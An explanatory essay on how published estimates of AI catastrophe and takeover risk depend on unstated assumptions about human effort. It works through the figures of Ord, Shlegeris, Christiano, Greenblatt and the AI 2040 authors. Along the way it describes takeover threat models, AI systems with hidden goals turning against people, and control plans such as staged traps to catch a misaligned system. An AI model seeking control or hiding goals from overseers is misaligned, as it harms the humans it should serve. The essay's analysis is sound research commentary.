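# Risk Estimates That Assume a Plan Is Carried Out, and Estimates for the World Without It

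## What a risk estimate assumes about human effort

People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often give a single percentage for how likely they think it is to end in catastrophe, a number nicknamed "p(doom)" online. They usually mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the quoted figures are instead for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Some or all of humanity might survive a takeover. Both outcomes depend on what people do in the meantime, such as how much safety research they fund and what precautions AI companies take. Any percentage therefore depends on an assumption about human effort, which people often leave unstated. Michael Aird, who collected dozens of these figures in a public database, warned its readers that "It's often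 hard to be sure precisely what is being estimated".

Because of that missing assumption, two researchers can agree on every fact and still give different numbers. Suppose both have studied a plan in which a research programme builds a reliable test for whether an AI system is hiding its aims, and the leading AI companies run the test on every new model before using it. Both think the plan would help a great deal but doubt that it will happen. One puts the risk at 10%, assuming the companies run the test. The other puts it at 34%, allowing for the likelihood that they never do. A listener would think the first researcher more optimistic and might look for a technical disagreement that does not exist.

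### Four estimates and one formula

Distinguishing the two answers requires conditional probability, which is the probability of one event if another happens. A commuter might carry an umbrella on 30% of all days but on 90% of rainy days. The 90% is a conditional probability, written P(umbrella | rain), where the vertical bar means "given". The 90% alone doesn't show how often it rains, so a commuter in a desert and a commuter in rainy Bergen could both truthfully report it. Similarly, "10% given the plan" is compatible with any view about whether the plan will go ahead.

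With that in hand, four estimates need separate names.

- The overall estimate is the probability of catastrophe given everything the estimator expects people to do, including the chance that they carry out the plan.
- The plan-conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe if people carry out a named plan.
- The default-world estimate is the probability of catastrophe if they do not carry out that plan and everyone else acts as they then would.
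- The no-further-effort estimate is the probability of catastrophe if nobody adds to existing safety efforts. Many writers call this "business as usual".

A fifth number connects the first three. The execution probability is the probability that people carry out the plan as described, written P(plan) below. Since the plan either goes ahead or does not, every possible catastrophe falls on one side or the other, and the overall risk is the sum of the two sides:

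P(catastrophe) = P(plan) × P(catastrophe | plan) + P(no plan) × P(catastrophe | no plan)

Suppose both researchers give the plan a 20% chance of going ahead, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it does and 40% if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34, or 34%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the plan goes ahead in 20, and 2 of those end in catastrophe. It does not go ahead in the other 80, and 32 of those end in catastrophe.

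"10%", "40%" and "34%" therefore express one set of beliefs. A third colleague who shared those beliefs and wanted to stress how badly the world needs the test could just as honestly say 40%. The 2% in the sum is the chance that the plan goes ahead and catastrophe follows anyway, which is easy to mistake for the 10%.

With these numbers in the formula, each ten-point increase in the probability that the plan is carried out lowers the overall risk by three points. If a large donor appeared and the researchers raised their estimate of that probability from 20% to 50%, their overall risk estimate would fall from 34% to 25%, though they had learned nothing new about AI. Someone following only the overall estimate might conclude that the technical problem had become easier.

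Another researcher might reach the same overall figure as the first two while disagreeing with them about both how likely the plan is to go ahead and how much it would help. If this researcher thinks the plan is 60% likely to go ahead and would lower the risk only from 40% to 30%, the overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.40, which is again 34%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made two related complaints about p(doom) in remarks reproduced in a LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He said that "you want action-conditional doom", and that people with the same number may hold very different models of the world. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy that they think would prevent extinction. One commenter objected that this question treats prevention as all or nothing, though any real policy leaves some risk, and wondered whether Yudkowsky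 meant a policy that leaves 50%, 10% or 1%. A plan-conditional estimate answers that objection because it gives the risk that remains under the policy. Another commenter thought it reasonable to ask for an overall probability of AI takeover, but said that the numbers most worth discussing in practice are those that assume a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

An overall estimate of p(doom) allows for what people might do about AI risk by averaging over it, but someone who hears only the average can't recover what went into it. A commenter on *Stop talking about p doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum was therefore only half right, for such estimates, to complain that p(doom) "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk" and so comes to look like a constant of nature. Aird sorted the database into unconditional and conditional estimates, and illustrated the conditional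 ones with the chance that a nuclear war, if one occurred, would cause an existential catastrophe. The condition in that example is an event, the nuclear war, so an estimate can be unconditional in Aird's sense and still depend on an unstated assumption about how hard people will try.

### When other people still act

Suppose the two researchers also think that the risk would be 50% if nobody added anything to the safety work already under way. This no-further-effort estimate is ten percentage points above their default-world estimate, because other people would still add to safety work if the plan were dropped. Another laboratory may build a cruder test, or a government may demand inspections after an accident. The people the plan would have hired will also find other work, some of it useful.

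The 40% is an average over such responses. Perhaps, without the plan, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody steps in, which leaves the risk at 50%, and a two-in-three chance that others do enough to bring it down to 35%. One third of 50% plus two thirds of 35% is 40%. The no-further-effort figure is not a separate term in the formula for overall risk. Someone who puts it there by mistake gets 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 42%, which neither researcher believes. Using 50% as the baseline also overstates the plan's benefit. Reducing the risk to 10% looks like an improvement of 40 points, but other people's efforts would have achieved ten of those points anyway.

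The default world is usually safer than the no-further-effort world. But if the plan's collapse led companies to cut safety work they already do, the risk estimate for the default world would be higher than the no-further-effort estimate.

The LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's remarks similarly argues for separating at least two numbers: the risk if developers build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the risk all things considered. A commenter replied that developers will use the techniques available at the time, so the first number may greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also predicted that when one person quoted the figure for present conditions, someone else would hear it as a forecast of where the world is heading.

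"No further effort" is hard to define for AI. Companies make their systems controllable and reliable partly because customers will not pay for a product that does not follow their instructions, so no clear line divides safety work from ordinary engineering. Some estimators avoid this problem by excluding only one group's additional work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview, Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety, guessed that there was a roughly 90% chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists" (people who give great weight to the far future). This is a default-world estimate in which the "plan" is any additional work by longtermists, and everyone else's efforts stay in place.

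### Which decision needs which estimate

Researchers, funders, companies and governments need different estimates. A researcher choosing between projects should compare each project's plan-conditional estimate with its default-world estimate. The gap is only a first indication of what the project might achieve, because worlds in which people carry out a plan tend to differ in other ways too. A funder needs both estimates and the execution probability, because a grant buys only a chance that the plan goes ahead. The Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed in 2022, ran an essay contest on such probabilities, and Alex Bates's entry, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gave a best estimate of 1.6%. An AI company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably assume precautions that it controls and has already paid for, but it has to put a probability on everything that depends on others. A government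 weighing a new law should start with the default-world estimate, treating the law as the plan: the risk if the law fails, given how companies would then act. The overall estimate suits people who cannot affect the outcome but have to prepare for it. The no-further-effort estimate is useful for arguing that somebody should work on the problem at all, but it is a poor guide to whether one more project is worth funding.

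The overall estimate can mislead people who are deciding whether to make an effort, because it already takes that effort into account. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, and space agencies were practically certain to deflect it, the overall risk of an impact would be close to zero. A finance minister who cancelled the deflection mission for that reason would have understood the estimate correctly, but cancelling would raise the risk to close to 100%. The minister needed that second figure, the default-world estimate, to make the decision.

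### What counts as carrying out a plan

The discussion so far has treated a plan as either carried out or not. Real plans pass through stages, and people say that a plan was "carried out" when it has reached any of several. They may mean that a donor funded it, that a team hired the staff, or that the team finished the work, whether or not the result did what everyone hoped. They may also mean that the intended users adopted the result.

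Suppose the testing plan lowers the risk from 40% to 10% only if the companies adopt the test. Otherwise the risk stays at 40%, even if the test works. Suppose also that out of 100 futures, the plan is funded in 80 and staffed in 60, and the test is finished in 40, works in 30, and is adopted by the companies in 20. Each meaning of "carried out" then gives a different pair of numbers.

| Meaning of "carried out" | Execution probability | Plan-conditional estimate | Overall estimate |
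|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 80% | 32.5% | 34% |
| Staffed | 60% | 30% | 34% |
| Finished | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| Successful (the test works) | 30% | 20% | 34% |
| Adopted (the companies use it) | 20% | 10% | 34% |

The estimate in the top row comes from counting futures. Of the 80 futures with funding, 20 lead to adoption, and 2 of those end in catastrophe. The other 60 carry a 40% risk, which adds 24 catastrophes, for a total of 26 out of 80, or 32.5%. The overall estimate is the same in every row because the rows are based on the same beliefs. The plan-conditional estimate ranges from 32.5% down to 10%, and a grant applicant could truthfully quote any figure in that column. Combining figures from different rows, however, is misleading. Using the 80% chance of funding with the 10% risk after adoption gives 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 16%, which is less than half the overall estimate that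 the beliefs support.

Some descriptions of a plan go further and include its result. If the plan is to "solve alignment", which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, the risk given the plan is low almost by definition, and the execution probability has to account for all the difficulty. Other descriptions don't say who would act. One reader of Yudkowsky's question about the smallest sufficient policy asked whether it would be a United Nations treaty or a policy of American regulators, the heads of the top laboratories or a single charitable funder. The execution probability would be very different for each. Plans also go ahead late or at half their size. The formula can include a term for each version, its probability multiplied by the risk under it, but the estimator has to list the versions first.

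Climate scientists label their assumptions about human effort more clearly. Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a separate warming figure for each of several assumptions about what governments do. In UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming over the century. If governments fully implement their pledges, the figure is 2.5°C, or 2.3°C including pledges that some countries made dependent on outside help. Adding their longer-term net-zero promises lowers it to 1.9°C. Governments could also keep their pledges and still miss the goal behind them. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the following year's report, puts the emissions cut from fully implemented pledges at 11–15% by 2035, while even the path with the smallest possible overshoot of the 1.5°C limit requires 45%.

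News reports sometimes leave out the assumption behind an estimate. The 2026 report projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) presented the lower figure as the world's current course.

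## Published estimates that leave the assumption unclear

The best-known figures for AI risk have no label as clear as UNEP's "current policies". Most of the people who gave these figures stated an assumption about human effort, but in another chapter, in a preface added later, or in the second half of a sentence. Other people then repeated the figures without the assumption.

### A response that Ord expected

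Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (March 2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at one in ten. Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, expected humanity to recognise the danger and take significant steps against it, and he included that expectation in the one-in-six estimate. He thought the risk would be about one in three if people carried on as usual, and that enough effort might eliminate it.

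One in six is therefore an overall estimate, and one in three is a no-further-effort estimate. The risk if a serious response were certain would have to be lower than one in six, though readers often say that the one in six "assumes" such a response. Suppose the only possibilities are that humanity responds seriously or carries on as usual. If Ord thought a serious response 80% likely, the risk given that response would be one in eight, because 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.333 comes to one in six. If he thought it 60% likely, the risk given the response would be about one in eighteen. Accepting both of Ord's figures means accepting that a serious response is at least 50% likely, because at any lower probability, even a response that removed all the risk would leave the overall risk above one in six.

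This expectation is easy to leave out. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) wrote in their introduction to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that humanity's "recklessness" was putting the future at grave risk, and they gave Ord's estimate of that risk as one in six. Ord's estimate if humanity stayed reckless was nearer one in three. In the interview, Ord also explained his estimate of one in ten for AI. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. The 20% explicitly assumes that the machine exists, but it also implicitly assumes the safety work that Ord expected people to do first, so it is too low for a world in which they build the machine carelessly.

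Michael Aird noticed a different ambiguity in the one in ten. In Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the question is which AI catastrophes the figure counts. Ord had not defined "unaligned AI" precisely, and Aird listed five candidates:

- systems that do not even try to follow their operators' wishes
- systems that try, and make a catastrophic mistake
- systems that faithfully obey a malicious operator
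- systems that serve values humanity would reject on reflection
- systems with no aims of their own that upset something else, such as the balance between nuclear powers

If Ord had counted only some of these, the total risk from AI could be well above one in ten.

Aird wrote a post on what Ord's estimates meant without mentioning that they allowed for efforts to reduce the risks. He added Ord's passage about this in the comments, as context he "perhaps should've given". A commenter suggested moving the passage into the post, and wanted people to give separate risk estimates for the current trajectory, for a society that acts more wisely, and for one that makes major mistakes.

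Ord returned to several of the risks, including climate change, in 2024. In a July 2026 interview he argued that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) was probably a decade away. He also thought that a ban on superintelligence was possible, as was a treaty on it between the United States and China. These views concern how long people have to organise a serious response and how likely one is. Someone could change their mind about either and revise the one in six without learning anything new about how AI systems behave.

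### A plan that Shlegeris did not expect companies to follow

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a talk in San Francisco in early 2023 about what an AI company should do if it had to align a transformative system soon. He imagined a company called Magma that was close to building one. Magma's system might seize power, but if Magma held back, a less careful rival might cause a catastrophe. Under the plan he described, Magma's staff would use their existing AI systems to help judge the new system's answers, since people alone might miss a manipulative one. They would also stage fake opportunities for the new system to cause a catastrophe and see whether it took them.

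In his preface to the published transcript, Shlegeris wrote that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, he saw "something like 10-20% chance that this leads to AI takeover". This estimate is clearly conditional on the plan, and he also thought it likely that "something even riskier will happen". Anyone who quoted 10–20% as Shlegeris's p(doom) in 2023 was therefore probably understating it.

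How much too low the estimate is depends on probabilities that he did not give. Suppose there was a 30% chance that companies would follow the plan (15% risk), a 60% chance that they would do something worse (35% risk), and a 10% chance that they would be far more careful (1% risk). The overall estimate would then be about 26%.

The talk made this misreading easy, as Shlegeris partly admitted at the time. He said he would "blend between talking prescriptively and descriptively", because he expected much of what companies ought to do to look obvious to them when the time came. That is a claim about how likely the plan is to be carried out, and a listener who accepted it had good reason to treat the risk under the plan as a forecast.

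Shlegeris took much of this back in the preface. He regretted his attitude to the risk, which now seemed to him "way too blasé", and called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose a risk of that size on the world. He blamed the lapse partly on his earlier estimates, which were so much higher that 10–20% felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people more pessimistic than he was, so he tended to defend a plan as likelier to succeed than they thought. He had also become more hopeful that companies could be made to go more slowly in the last stages and produce much better arguments that their systems were safe. He thought people might aim for "an overall 1% chance of AI takeover" instead of settling for about 10%. The 1% is explicitly an overall figure, but the 10% could be either another overall target or the risk that remains under his plan.

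Later authors have distinguished the cases more clearly. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Shlegeris think through the talk, has since given separate risk figures for several plans. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the five possible futures of a project called AI 2040 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Whether a fix exists and whether anyone will use it

In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described a change in his outlook but gave no percentage. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. LawZero's main idea is Scientist AI, Bengio's term for a model trained to estimate what is true, with no goals of its own and no stake in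 whether it pleases its users. Fortune's headline for the interview extended his optimism to "humanity's future".

Bengio made a narrower claim to Goldman. He was "very confident that it is possible to build" AI systems without hidden goals, and he thought his team could do it in "a reasonable number of years". He was much gloomier about adoption. He said competition was driving the leading companies towards ever more powerful agents, and he did not think a technical solution would be enough, since people could misuse even a safe method.

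Bengio made the distinction clearer in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin. LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions with government help. Training a full-scale rival to the leading models from scratch would cost billions, which companies, governments or philanthropists would have to supply. Bengio thought the companies were too absorbed in keeping up with one another to try a different approach, and he conceded that they could hardly judge his because he had not yet published the mathematics. He said there was no guarantee that the research would succeed. He called it "the most crazy, dangerous bet" to let AI systems that nobody could trust design their own successors, as the industry was on track to do.

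Bengio distinguishes whether Scientist AI can be built from whether it will be adopted, but he didn't keep the two separate when he ranked the dangers. He told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was now probably more likely than loss of control, because "I now see a path to actually avoid loss of control", at least the unintended kind. But a way to avoid loss of control lowers its probability only to the extent that people are likely to use it. If the risk were 30% without Scientist AI and 2% with it, a 10% chance that the leading companies adopt it would lower the overall risk to 27.2%, and an 80% chance would lower it to 7.6%.

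Some optimism is reasonable even so, because a method can't be carried out until someone has thought of it. Bengio told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no notion of how to fix the problem. But "a big margin" is unquantified. It could describe his confidence in the science, his overall estimate, or both, and the two can change by very different amounts.

### Estimates that assume little extra effort

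Other estimators instead asked how things might go if hardly anyone did more. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote about a "minimal-dignity" future, borrowing Yudkowsky's use of "dignity" for how creditable humanity's efforts look. He assumed essentially no growth in the size or influence of the communities and research fields that focus on existential risk from misaligned AI, and no highly surprising insights from them. Even then, he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover.

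That figure is a lower bound, so subtracting it from 100 gives a takeover risk of anything below 90%, and it would be wrong to report that Karnofsky put the risk at 90%. The scenario is also less bleak than its name suggests. AI companies keep working in it, and Karnofsky expected that they might do a good deal of useful safety work for commercial reasons. They might train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, or attack their own models with hostile inputs because they fear lawsuits. With luck, this would produce safe systems of roughly human ability, which could then do much of the alignment research. He compared such a world to a bednet full of holes, which may still protect a sleeper from malaria.

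Karnofsky added, "This is not meant to make anyone relax!" A little more work changes the odds more when the outcome could go either way than when humanity is almost certainly doomed or almost certainly safe. His estimate also starts from early 2023. Since then the field has grown, and the British and American governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. The minimal-dignity future did not happen, so his figure cannot serve as a present-day estimate for a world with no further effort.

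Rohin Shah's 90% estimate from 2019 appears in three wordings. An interviewer asked him how likely things were to "go well" by default, with no extra safety research or similar work by "us". The AI Impacts summary quoted earlier replaced "us" with current longtermists and "go well" with no human extinction from AI systems working against people. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened this to a 90% chance "that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention".

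Bergal's version could suggest that nobody intervenes at all, but Bergal also reported that Shah's main reasons for optimism were that AI would develop gradually and that AI researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. If researchers stopped correcting those problems, he would have had little basis for the 90%. "Safe" also means much more than survival. When a commenter set the wordings side by side, Shah preferred the long one about longtermists and extinction. He added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. The short version also omits that the number was his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account.

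Another commenter objected to Bergal calling the 90% "unusually large" without evidence of what other safety researchers thought. The commenter said readers who took Shah for an outlier might raise their own estimates to match a consensus nobody had measured.

Shah later joined Google DeepMind. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said that nobody had very compelling arguments that AI made by machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. More recently he told Wiblin that company safety teams were "probably the biggest force" for making AI systems safe at a technical level. The 2019 wording is now hard to apply because it excludes additional work by longtermists but includes the companies' own work, and the work of a longtermist on a company safety team falls into both categories.

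The word "default" is also ambiguous in arguments for doom. Kokotajlo expects the default trajectory, meaning the course the world takes if people don't change it, to end in AI takeover and human extinction. Karnofsky used the word in two ways in his 2023 essay, and only the first is about effort. He called danger "likely by default", meaning without special countermeasures, and he called the idea that luck could be enough "the strong default on priors", meaning the view that others have to argue him out of.

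The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what follows if somebody builds superintelligence. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. A reader could believe the title, expect governments to enforce a worldwide ban, and hold a low overall estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to bring about such a ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away copies of the book in "celebration of still being alive and fighting".

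### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes what he called his most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The sentence includes no probability or condition, so the natural reading is an overall estimate.

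Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant. If developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could, he thought a takeover within the three years would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower because governments would slow development, but said it would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. The only number in this passage, roughly 50%, is for the fastest course of development, and he gave no figure for the lower risk on which his three-year warning rests.

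A week later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about a shorter period, the coming year, and he answered that takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down, so the 10% allows for some slowing. The figure is rough, since he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Dividing the 10% by the third to get a 30% risk of takeover from superintelligence is not valid, because the first figure allows for slowing and the second rules it out.

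Journalists and bloggers treated the condition differently. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported the three-year warning but left out both the coin flip and the hope that governments would slow AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, put the one-year figure in the headline and explained in the text that racing ahead would make the risk worse. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, opened by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over "the next year or so". Christiano's coin toss referred to three years on the most reckless course, and was close to the worst odds he described. Wilkins quoted Christiano's condition in full two paragraphs later, although it contradicts that opening.

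The full headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds the condition that AI labs take no proactive steps, and the article warns that the figure is not an unconditional probability. This condition differs from Christiano's, however. A company can fall well short of full speed and still take no proactive steps, and Christiano had placed his hopes in governments. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) came closest to the original condition, attaching the 50% to a world in which "we press ahead as fast as we can". Mowshowitz then gave his own opinion that a significant slowdown seemed unlikely, which a reader can dispute while still accepting the estimate as Christiano's.

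Christiano has said a little about the chance of slowing down. Gibbs reported that when he joined the board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". On the podcast he called for companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft. According to Constantin, he thought such a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, and admitted that few people shared his view. This execution probability depends on that agreement, and he did not say how likely the agreement was.

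### Four questions to ask of a stated figure

A short public statement has no room for every condition, so it can reasonably leave out minor ones that every AI forecast shares, such as that chip factories keep running and no nuclear war intervenes. Leaving out the main condition is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares fitted theirs into a book title, and "if developers go as fast as they can" would fit into most headlines. Ord, Shlegeris and Christiano all stated their main assumption, so part of the blame lies with the people who repeated their figures without it. Shah's 90% was a rough guess in a conversation, and it would be odd to interpret its wording strictly.

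A listener can recover the rest, or find out that it is missing, by asking four questions.

- **Who acts?** "We" can mean humanity, the AI companies or a few hundred researchers.
- **With what resources?** A response on today's budgets and one that costs billions may go by the same name.
- **Is success assumed?** The figure may depend on any stage of the plan, from funding to adoption.
- **By when?** There can be two dates, one for the effort and one for the catastrophe. Shlegeris's ten years were a limit on when companies deploy the AI, while Christiano's three years were a limit on when a takeover happens.

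| Statement | Who acts | Resources | Success assumed? | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: one in six | Humanity as a whole | "Significant steps", no amount | No; he averages over how people respond | Catastrophe within 100 years |
| Shlegeris: 10–20% | AI companies | Techniques much like those of 2023 | Companies follow the plan, which may still fail | Deployment within ten years |
| Bengio: "a big margin" | LawZero, then whoever adopts its method | $35 million raised, billions needed | Confident of the science, doubtful of adoption | "A reasonable number of years" |
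| Karnofsky: better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover | Companies, for their own reasons | A safety field no larger than in 2023 | No | Not stated |
| Shah: about 90% chance of no extinction | Everyone, but longtermists add nothing | Not stated | Expects researchers to fix problems as they arise | Not stated |
| Christiano: coin flip | Developers at full speed | The easiest methods | No | Takeover within three years |

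Only Bengio's row contains a sum of money, and it shows how far his plan was from being funded. The blanks matter most when someone compares two people's figures. Shah's 10% chance of extinction and Shlegeris's 10–20% chance of takeover are similar numbers based on different assumptions. Shah left out extra work by longtermists, while Shlegeris assumed that companies would follow a plan he doubted they would follow.

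## Estimates that give the risk under each plan separately

Shah and Shlegeris each estimated the risk under one set of assumptions, and neither gave an estimate under the other's. Other researchers have listed the main plans that governments and companies might follow and estimated the risk under each. If they also estimate how likely each plan is, readers can calculate an overall estimate and see how much each plan contributes to it.

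### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, listed five plans in descending order of the political will they need.

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on safety. It then hands the work over to AI systems quickly, and perhaps clumsily.
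- Plan D assumes that the company's leaders give little support. A small team inside the company gets a limited amount of computing power and does what it can.
- Plan E is what remains when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the main task is to build political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so his overall estimate must lie between the two. Plan E may be worse than a world with no further effort, since several companies already have safety teams at least as strong as the one in Plan D.

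After weighing the risks against the probability of each plan, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, even though Plan A is much safer. Figures he gave the next year for AI 2040, a scenario he wrote with five others that has a similar list of plans, help explain why. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide published by a Japanese AI consultancy, reports that he put the takeover risk at about 20% under that scenario's Plan C and 45% under its Plan D. If those figures also fit his earlier list, moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 percentage points of risk, and moving from D to C removes another 25. Moving from C to A removes only 13 more, and it requires an international agreement instead of a change of mind at one company.

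### AI 2040 and the alternatives to Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, became known in 2025 for AI 2027, a forecast in story form of a race to superintelligence that ends badly. Its follow-up, published in July 2026, describes what the group would like to happen instead. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and to check each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers publish nearly all their research so outsiders can spot dangerous work and other companies can catch up. Each country can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses.

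In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the project considers it "plausible enough to aim for". But Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told 80,000 Hours that readers should by default take everything except the main recommendations as a forecast of what would follow if governments adopted them. The 90-page scenario is therefore a forecast conditional on the plan being adopted.

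A supplement by Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compares Plan A with the alternatives. The table gives his figures as Hamamoto reported them in October 2026, but converts the chance of avoiding takeover into the risk of takeover.

| Plan | What happens | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown with open research | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
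| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US buys time with regulation at home | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column shows the range of answers from five of the authors. Lifland alone supplied the risks and the chances of a great future. All five rated Plan D the most likely path. Another option, Plan S, would halt frontier development indefinitely, and the supplement includes its likelihood under "Other".

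Under Plan A, Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding AI takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. In the remaining 30%, AI systems do not seize control but something else goes wrong. The authors worry, for instance, that a president or chief executive could use AI to become a dictator. The first version of Hamamoto's guide reported the 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. In October, Hamamoto corrected this to the chance of a great future if governments attempt Plan A, and explained that the chance of Plan A happening was a separate estimate of 3–15%. Multiplying the two gives about a 1–6% chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future.

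Combining Lifland's risks with the five authors' likelihoods gives a rough overall estimate of takeover risk, though no single author holds exactly that set of beliefs. The most optimistic version uses the highest likelihood anyone gave for Plans A, B, C+ and C, and the lowest for Plan D. These happen to add up to 100% and give an average risk of 56%. The most pessimistic version uses the lowest likelihoods for the better plans and the highest for Plan D. These add up to 79%, and scaling them up to 100% gives an average risk of 67%. Both results are at least twice the 28% risk under the plan that the authors recommend.

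These sums are also approximate because Lifland's figures are medians over different ways of carrying out each plan, while the formula for the overall estimate needs averages. If a plan had three equally likely versions, with risks of 10%, 28% and 85%, the median would be 28% and the average 41%.

Separate figures also make it easier to see what people disagree about. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt nearly agree on how likely Plan D is, at 30% and 28%, but they put the takeover risk under it at 90% and 45%. They disagree about how dangerous AI would be if companies raced to build it. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, agrees with Kokotajlo that the takeover risk under Plan C is roughly 70%. But Larsen thinks Plan D is 50% likely, so he and Kokotajlo disagree about politics.

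The authors have large technical disagreements. Their estimates of takeover risk under Plan C range from Greenblatt's 20% to Larsen and Kokotajlo's 70%, a gap slightly wider than the one between Lifland's figures for Plan A and Plan D. The estimated risk can therefore depend as much on whose figures a reader accepts as on which plan governments choose.

### What Kokotajlo expects overall

Kokotajlo's answers to 80,000 Hours seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. He thought researchers would probably solve alignment if people carried out Plan A really well, though according to the interview's summary he saw a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under that plan. If companies kept racing as they are, he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. Taking everything into account, he thought "we are not going to solve these problems in time".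 The same summary puts the authors' probability of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, which explains why he is pessimistic overall despite his hopes for the plan.

Hamamoto mentions a figure of 70% that Kokotajlo has cited in interviews. If that is his overall estimate and covers the same outcomes as the 15% estimate for Plan A, it implies an estimate for the default world that depends on how likely Plan A is. If Plan A has a 20% chance of happening, it contributes 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, to the overall risk. The other 67 points must come from the 80% of futures without Plan A, so the risk in those futures is 0.67 ÷ 0.80, or about 84%. If Plan A has only a 5% chance, the risk without it is about 73%. Because the total is fixed at 70%, a higher chance of Plan A implies a higher risk in the default world.

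The 70% may not be an overall estimate at all, since Kokotajlo also puts the takeover risk under Plan C at roughly 70%. His other figures do point to an overall estimate of about that size, however. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and a 15% risk, Plan D has his 30% chance and 90% risk, and everything else is as dangerous as Plan C:

0.10 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.705

The overall estimate is then about 70%, and the default-world estimate is about 77%. The weakest assumption is the one about "everything else", which covers both a complete shutdown and courses worse than Plan D.

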